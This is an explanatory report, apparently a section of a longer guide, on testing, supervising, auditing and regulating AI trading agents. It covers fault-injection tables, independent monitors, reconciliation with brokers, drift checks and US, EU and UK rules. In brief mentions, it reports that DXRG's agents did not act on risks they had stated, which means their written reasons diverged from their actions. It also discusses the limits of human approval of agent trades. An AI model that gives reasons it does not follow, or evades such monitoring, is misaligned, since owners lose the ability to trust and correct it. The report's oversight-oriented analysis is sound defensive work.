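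Fin-Analyst has the best result of these and finished first among the agents entered for Tesla, but the contest covered 33 trading days of one stock. The agent's Sharpe ratio of 4.10 has a standard error of about 2.8, and picking the winner of a contest introduces the same selection bias as picking the best of many backtests.

Wang's test has the most data. Across 91 runs of six models in three periods, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common styles of stock explains. This excess return averaged −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. A plain trend-following rule made 19.0 per cent in 2026, more than any model averaged. Agents lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash. Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one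 run of each model isn't enough to rank them.

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) recorded several models' daily stock recommendations as they were made. The resulting portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal return, and the models mostly recommended companies that were getting media attention. DXRG compared its futures agents with human traders on the same exchange over four days in August 2026. Barton and colleagues report that the agents made money on 41 per cent of completed trades and the humans on 50 per cent.

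Success in one market may not carry over to another. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models for 50 days on stocks and prediction markets and found that doing well in one did not mean doing well in the other. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model.

These tests could miss a real edge. ThinkAdvisor quotes a former hedge fund data scientist, Alexander Izydorczyk, who argues that anyone whose agent works will keep quiet about it. Most of the models tested are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. A stronger model might do better, but the one direct comparison gives little evidence of this. DXRG replayed 416 recorded situations from seven days with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-Plus.

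A new agent should therefore have to beat both the index and simple alternatives. In *FORESIGHT-9* (2026), which tested agents on simulated futures, splitting the money equally beat 31 of 36 agent runs. So did weighting each asset by the inverse of its volatility, a basic form of volatility sizing.

### Breaking the system on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a program responds. The builder puts a small piece of code between the program and each outside service, and that code delays, drops or changes messages while the program runs unmodified. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects errors, 15-second delays, altered responses and repeated calls this way. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) generates its faults from a fixed random seed, so a builder can replay the same sequence after fixing a bug.

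On a paper account, a test of the example system with the controls recommended so far could include these faults:

| Fault | How to cause it | The program passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price | Return last week's close with its old date | It sends no order in that stock and alerts the owner |
| Wrong price | Return 1 instead of 100 | The second price feed or the share limit blocks the order |
| Lost reply | Let the broker accept an order, then drop the confirmation | The account ends with one order, and the records match |
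| Duplicate orders | Send the same purchase five times with new identifiers | The limit per stock stops the second |
| Partial fill | Report 120 shares out of 200 | It records 120 and never sells more |
| Lost connection | Cut the network for ten minutes after a purchase | The stop-loss is still at the broker, and trading stays frozen until the records match |
| Missing news | Return no articles for any stock | It blocks purchases and keeps existing holdings |
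| Runaway loop | Send a small order every second, then use the kill switch | No order follows, and the stop-losses remain |

A lost reply from the broker is the hardest of these cases. Resending the order with the same identifier prevents a double purchase, but the program still has to check the order's status with the broker, or it may record shares the account doesn't hold.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested crash recovery in an agent that updated alerts and support tickets. When the program crashed and repeated its request, three simpler versions each carried out the action twice in 117 of 200 trials. The version with full safeguards never did. Another version also avoided double updates, but it did not check the outside system after a crash. In all 100 trials in which it crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full safeguards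 cut speed to about a seventh, which hardly matters for a program that trades once a day.

Some of the faults introduced in testing should look like success. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces correct answers with wrong but plausible ones, which raise no error. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9 per cent of tool calls failed although the connection reported success. In another 48-hour window, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective exit order because the agents had hit a quota. After every purchase, the program should therefore check with the broker that the stop-loss exists, and alert the owner if it doesn't.

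A good outcome doesn't prove that a control worked. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may recover from a fault only because a later step happened to give it the correct information. The log should record which check stopped the order. The builder can also switch that check off and repeat the test, which should then fail.

One passed test is enough for a fixed rule such as a share limit, but faults that depend on timing need many repeated tests. Even if a program passes all 200 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

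EU rules require trading firms to run some of these tests, but someone trading alone has to schedule them. Traders should rerun all the tests after every change to the code, the model or the broker's interface. Knight Capital did not retest Power Peg after moving its counter.

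## Supervising and auditing a live system

After launch, a builder can rerun the tests whenever they change the program, but some changes happen without the builder's involvement. A model provider may update its model, a news feed may start tagging articles differently, or the market may stop behaving as it did in the training data. Supervision has to catch these changes early, and an audit has to check that the supervision works.

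### Who watches the program

The EU's main rules for trading algorithms, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (usually called RTS 6), require two parties to monitor a firm's algorithms in real time: the trader in charge, and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

ESMA interprets "independent" strictly. Whoever monitors the system alongside the trader must not report to the trader and must have enough authority to challenge them. The head of the trading desk therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does the IT department.

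Alerts also have to reach someone who will act on them in time, which did not happen at Knight Capital or Citigroup. Each alert should go to a named person, with a time limit for a reply and a default action, such as a freeze, if nobody answers.

Someone who runs a trading program alone can use a small second program as the independent watcher. It runs on another machine, reads the account through its own API key, takes prices from a second feed and can trigger a halt. A second language model that reads the same news and prices is a poor substitute, because a false story could mislead both models.

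The example system emails its owner only after a trade. It should also send a daily message with the count at every stage, for example 100 stocks checked, 12 orders proposed, 3 rejected, 9 sent and 8 filled. DXRG recommends reporting each stage separately, so that a high success rate at one stage can't hide failures at another.

### Reconciling with the broker

For each stock, the program's record and the broker's should satisfy

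yesterday's shares + shares bought − shares sold ± corporate actions = today's shares

Corporate actions, such as share splits, can cause a program to sell by mistake. Suppose a program holds 200 shares at $50 and has a stored stop price of $45. After a two-for-one split, the broker shows 400 shares at $25. If the program doesn't adjust the stop for the split, it will sell because the price is below $45, even though the holding is still worth $10,000.

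The same comparison should cover cash and open orders. Every holding should have one stop-loss order at the broker, for the right number of shares. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if those parties supply real-time data. For a program that trades once a day, one check before the morning run and another after the opening fills are enough.

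Some programs handle a mismatch by overwriting their own record with the broker's. This makes the numbers agree but erases the evidence of the fault. When a mismatch triggers a halt, the program should also log the difference.

### Checking the model for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the market or the model that makes past test results a poor guide to current behaviour. One common check, the population stability index, compares a model's recent inputs with those in its training data. The builder splits the training values of an input, such as RSI, into ten bands that each hold 10 per cent of them, then calculates

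index = sum over bands of (recent share − original share) × ln(recent share / original share)

If nothing has changed, the index is zero. If 30 per cent of recent readings fall into one band and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, it is 0.27. Practitioners often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A shift is a reason to look at the model's results, though it doesn't prove that the model has become worse.

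The results need careful counting, because stocks move together. Suppose the example system's classifier really is right 63 per cent of the time and makes 100 predictions a day. After 60 days it has made 6,000 predictions. If they were independent, its measured accuracy would stay within about 1.2 percentage points of 63 per cent 95 per cent of the time. If the correlation between correct predictions on any two stocks is 0.2, then

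effective predictions per day = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 4.8

The 60 days then count as about 290 independent predictions, which widens the normal range to 57 to 69 per cent. A reading of 60 per cent is within that range, but 55 per cent deserves an investigation. The baseline should come from paper trading, because the published 63 per cent may be too high.

A language model on a provider's server can also change without notice. The owner can replay 200 recorded situations every week and count the answers that differ from the originals. If the model normally changes 3 per cent of its answers between runs, about six will differ, and more than 11 differences suggest that something has changed.

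Deliberate updates can add up too. Suppose the owner retrains the classifier every month, and each version changes 2 per cent of the decisions on a fixed set of past days. Each update looks harmless compared with the previous version, but after a year up to 24 per cent of decisions may differ from those of the version that passed the tests. The owner should therefore compare each update with the last fully tested version. Repeating the full tests once 5 per cent of decisions differ is a reasonable rule, though nobody has tested it.

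### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor should first pick orders at random from the broker's statement and trace each one back to the data and model version that produced it. This can reveal orders that the program never logged. A second sample, taken from the program's log, can reveal orders that never reached the broker. If 5 per cent of the records are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty record.

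The auditor can then feed the stored inputs back into the stored version of the program. Fixed rules and a classifier should produce exactly the original order. A language model may not, so the auditor should run it many times and count how often it produces that order. The model's written reason for the trade is weaker evidence, since DXRG's futures agents didn't act on the risks they stated.

| Ask for | Warning sign |
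|---|---|
| A full trace of an order the auditor picks | The owner needs days to assemble it, or the model version is missing |
| The history of changes to the model, prompt, code and limits | Changes without a date, a reason or a test result |
| Results of the last kill-switch and fault tests | The tests are older than the latest change |
| Counts of blocked orders and alerts, with reply times | Blocks that never trigger, or alerts that nobody answered |
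| The list of people, programs and keys with access | The model can reach the limits or the logs |
| Every unexplained difference from the broker's record | None in a year, which may mean the program overwrites them |
| Reports on incidents and near misses | Reports only on incidents that lost money |

Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, lists the questions in a proposed "know your agent" check for trading agents. They cover who the agent acts for, what it may do, how its owner documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable.

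Logs are useful only if nobody can edit them undetected. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text produces a different code. If each log entry contains the hash of the one before, anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later hash. The program can email the newest hash to an outside address every evening, and a rewritten log will no longer match the emailed hash. DXRG warns that full logs can also expose credentials and private holdings, so the owner should limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

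### Reviewing an incident

A review should separate the time it took to notice a fault from the time it took to stop it. At Citigroup in 2022, faster cancellation could have saved three minutes at most, while a better alert could have saved eleven.

After an incident, the reviewer should ask which control ought to have caught the fault, and whether that control was missing, set too loosely or not connected. The review ends when the repaired program passes a new fault-injection test that reproduces the incident. ESMA expects firms to retest their pre-trade controls after any event that suggests they aren't working as designed, or after a major change in the market.

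Profitable mistakes deserve the same review as losing ones. An accidental double purchase has the same cause whether the stock then rises or falls, but the owner has less incentive to investigate a gain.

### The binding rules in December 2026

#### United States

Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule that Knight broke, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give their customers access to one. The broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that fall outside sensible price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

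The rule applies whether a person, a fixed trading rule or a language model produced the order. It doesn't bind a customer who trades only their own money, and it doesn't stop a small, valid order for the wrong stock. The owner is therefore still responsible for the limits described in earlier sections.

In 2026 the SEC proposed only minor changes to the Market Access Rule. On 11 June it proposed to scrap Rule 611. The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026) describes Rule 611 as requiring brokers and exchanges to route orders to the venue with the best quoted price. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists the Market Access Rule among several rules that would need matching edits. That rule refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders between exchanges, so the edits should not affect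 the checks on customers' orders. In November the SEC also proposed to restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail, the database that US regulators use to trace orders, and the industry group SIFMA welcomed the plan.

#### European Union

RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms. It normally doesn't cover private individuals who trade their own money through an ordinary online broker. A broker that gives a client direct electronic access to an exchange must apply its own controls to the client's orders, and if the client isn't an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

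Once a year, a firm has to assess its trading systems, its governance and its plans for keeping the business running. The risk management function writes a report on the assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants the report to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm complies with each.

RTS 6 also requires a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trade volume of the past six months. If the example system's busiest morning in that period produced 40 order messages, the test would use 80. A builder who uses a hosted language model should double the model calls as well. Such a test could have revealed the quota that kept DXRG's agents from placing their protective exits.

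#### United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU, so the same annual assessment and stress tests apply there. Firms must also follow MAR 7A, the algorithmic trading chapter of the FCA's Handbook. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the FCA's August 2025 review of trading firms' controls introduced no new rules but signalled continued scrutiny.

From 31 July to 16 October 2026, the FCA consulted on share trading in *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the plan would move RTS 7, the rules for trading venues, into the Handbook and revoke RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements. The firm's list of affected rules does not include RTS 6.

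### ESMA's briefing on learned models

ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 is non-binding guidance for national regulators and firms, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. It followed an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls, which regulators began after a Citigroup basket trade set off the 2022 crash in Nordic shares. The review found that most firms had such controls but that they varied widely and were not always robust.

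RTS 6 requires new tests after every material change to an algorithm. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules, such as adding a data feed, changing the kill switch or retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA says it is good practice to consider retesting after such changes, so retraining doesn't automatically require a new test.

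The briefing also warns that small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA sets no threshold, so each firm has to choose its own, as with the 5 per cent rule above. DXRG would add changes to the prompt, the agent's memory and its tools to the list of triggers. In its own tests, moving a single sentence in the prompt changed what its agents focused on.

Firms' pre-trade controls should account for signals from non-deterministic models, including generative AI. A firm that buys its model or algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for compliance and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, which ESMA takes to mean that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

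ESMA considers a trade algorithmic if a program determined its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approved the order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic.

Algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's strictest duties don't apply to it. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. A system that deals directly with people, such as a chatbot that takes trading instructions, may still have to meet the Act's transparency requirements.

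### Can a person approve every trade?

In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was running scenario analyses and simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding. It rejected their criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In a speech on 30 June, its deputy governor, Breeden, expressed doubt that a person could check every action an AI agent takes. Euronext described the speech as a shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

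Whether she is right depends on how often the program trades. An agent in DX Terminal Pro that ran 12 times an hour made 288 decisions a day. At the trading rates DXRG reported, that means about 8 trades a day on the lowest activity setting and 48 on the highest, or one every half hour. Few people could review that many for long without approving them out of habit. The example system sends only a handful of orders once a day, so its owner could easily read them all.

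The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI. Its recommendations would not be law, since the board relies on national authorities to act on them. In reply, DXRG, which builds trading agents and so has an interest in the outcome, proposed judging human oversight by what it achieves rather than by whether a person is present. Low-risk trades could be reviewed afterwards, while large or irreversible ones would need fixed limits or an approval threshold. If one in 20 of the busiest agent's trades exceeded the threshold, its owner would have to approve or reject two or three trades a day.

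DXRG adds that an approval must expire, and that the person approving an order must see both the exact order and the current state of the account. The Citigroup trader's confirmation screens showed only part of what was wrong.

### Are existing rules enough?

US regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) recalled how the agency made room for electronic trading in the 1990s. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he sees no need for an entirely new regime and expects scrutiny to focus on model governance, transparency and explainability. He did suggest possible rulemaking on how the definition of a broker applies to software-based trading interfaces.

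FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has been more cautious. It added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025), which DLA Piper (2025) read as expecting at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing. The next edition, published on 7 December 2026, went further. Its suggested practices include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, keeping detailed logs of their activity, and establishing clear authority to shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

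Taken literally, the first suggestion would rule out unsupervised execution by a broker's own agents. It doesn't forbid customers from connecting agents to their personal accounts, because these are suggested practices rather than rules, and FINRA oversees brokers, not their customers.

Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), made that case in a letter to the SEC on 23 June. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a broker's duties shrink when a customer uses a third-party agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Other questions cover order-size limits, herding, prompt injection and false information. The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025.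 The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

In *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, Bonabi (2026), a lawyer who founded a compliance software company, argues against changing the rules. He says brokers have let customers automate trades for decades and AI only changes how customers express their instructions. He would instead ask brokers what happens if the model is unavailable, how they handle an update that makes the same prompt produce different trades, and whether they could reconstruct an order six months later.

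His argument depends on the customer still making the investment decision, and he accepts that the legal analysis becomes harder as a product makes more of its own choices. In DX Terminal Pro, owners wrote strategies but couldn't pick individual trades. Someone who tells an agent to "beat the market" has delegated almost the entire decision.

In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator AFM holds trading firms fully accountable for self-learning models under the current rules, but wants supervisors to define clear accountability standards before anyone deploys trading agents at scale. It also asks whether regulators need more powers to intervene when models interact in ways that disrupt a market.

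Existing rules deal fairly well with a faulty order, because the broker must check every order regardless of what produced it. They are weaker when thousands of valid orders arrive together. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that connect to agents allow Claude. This doesn't show how many customers use Claude, but a broker could measure its own customers' use. DXRG recommends monitoring how concentrated agents' orders are and how many depend on the same model, which no single agent's owner can do.

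### Who pays when a retail customer's agent errs

Customers bear the losses from an agent's trades in nearly every case. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do, and the other platforms that Finder reviewed take the same position. In the same article, Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, said customers are responsible for an agent's trades as if they had placed them themselves. She thinks a customer is very unlikely to get such trades declared invalid.

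Brokerage account insurance doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing. If an agent at a solvent broker buys $5,000 of the wrong stock and it falls 20 per cent, no assets are missing, so the customer bears the $1,000 loss.

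A customer has a better claim if the broker made the error, for example by buying 100 shares when the agent ordered 10, or by ignoring a spending limit that the broker offered and the customer set. US securities law also voids any contract term, including a disclaimer, that waives a broker's legal duties. The lawmakers asked whether those duties cover a bad choice by an agent that the broker neither built nor recommended, which remains unresolved.

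Regulators hold a professional firm responsible for its algorithms even when another company supplied them, so the firm has less room to dispute its responsibility. The liability of the model's developer is the least settled, and the letter to the SEC asks what it should be.

Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects the first question in a dispute to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. Robinhood says its support staff can compare the customer's request with what the agent did. Customers should still keep their own copies of the instructions, the agent's replies and the broker's confirmations, since the broker is the opposing party. US brokerage contracts usually send such disputes to FINRA arbitration instead of a court.

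Owners can seldom undo a trade. US exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but generally only when the price was far from the market and a broker asks within 30 minutes, so an owner who first reads the log that evening is too late to request a cancellation.
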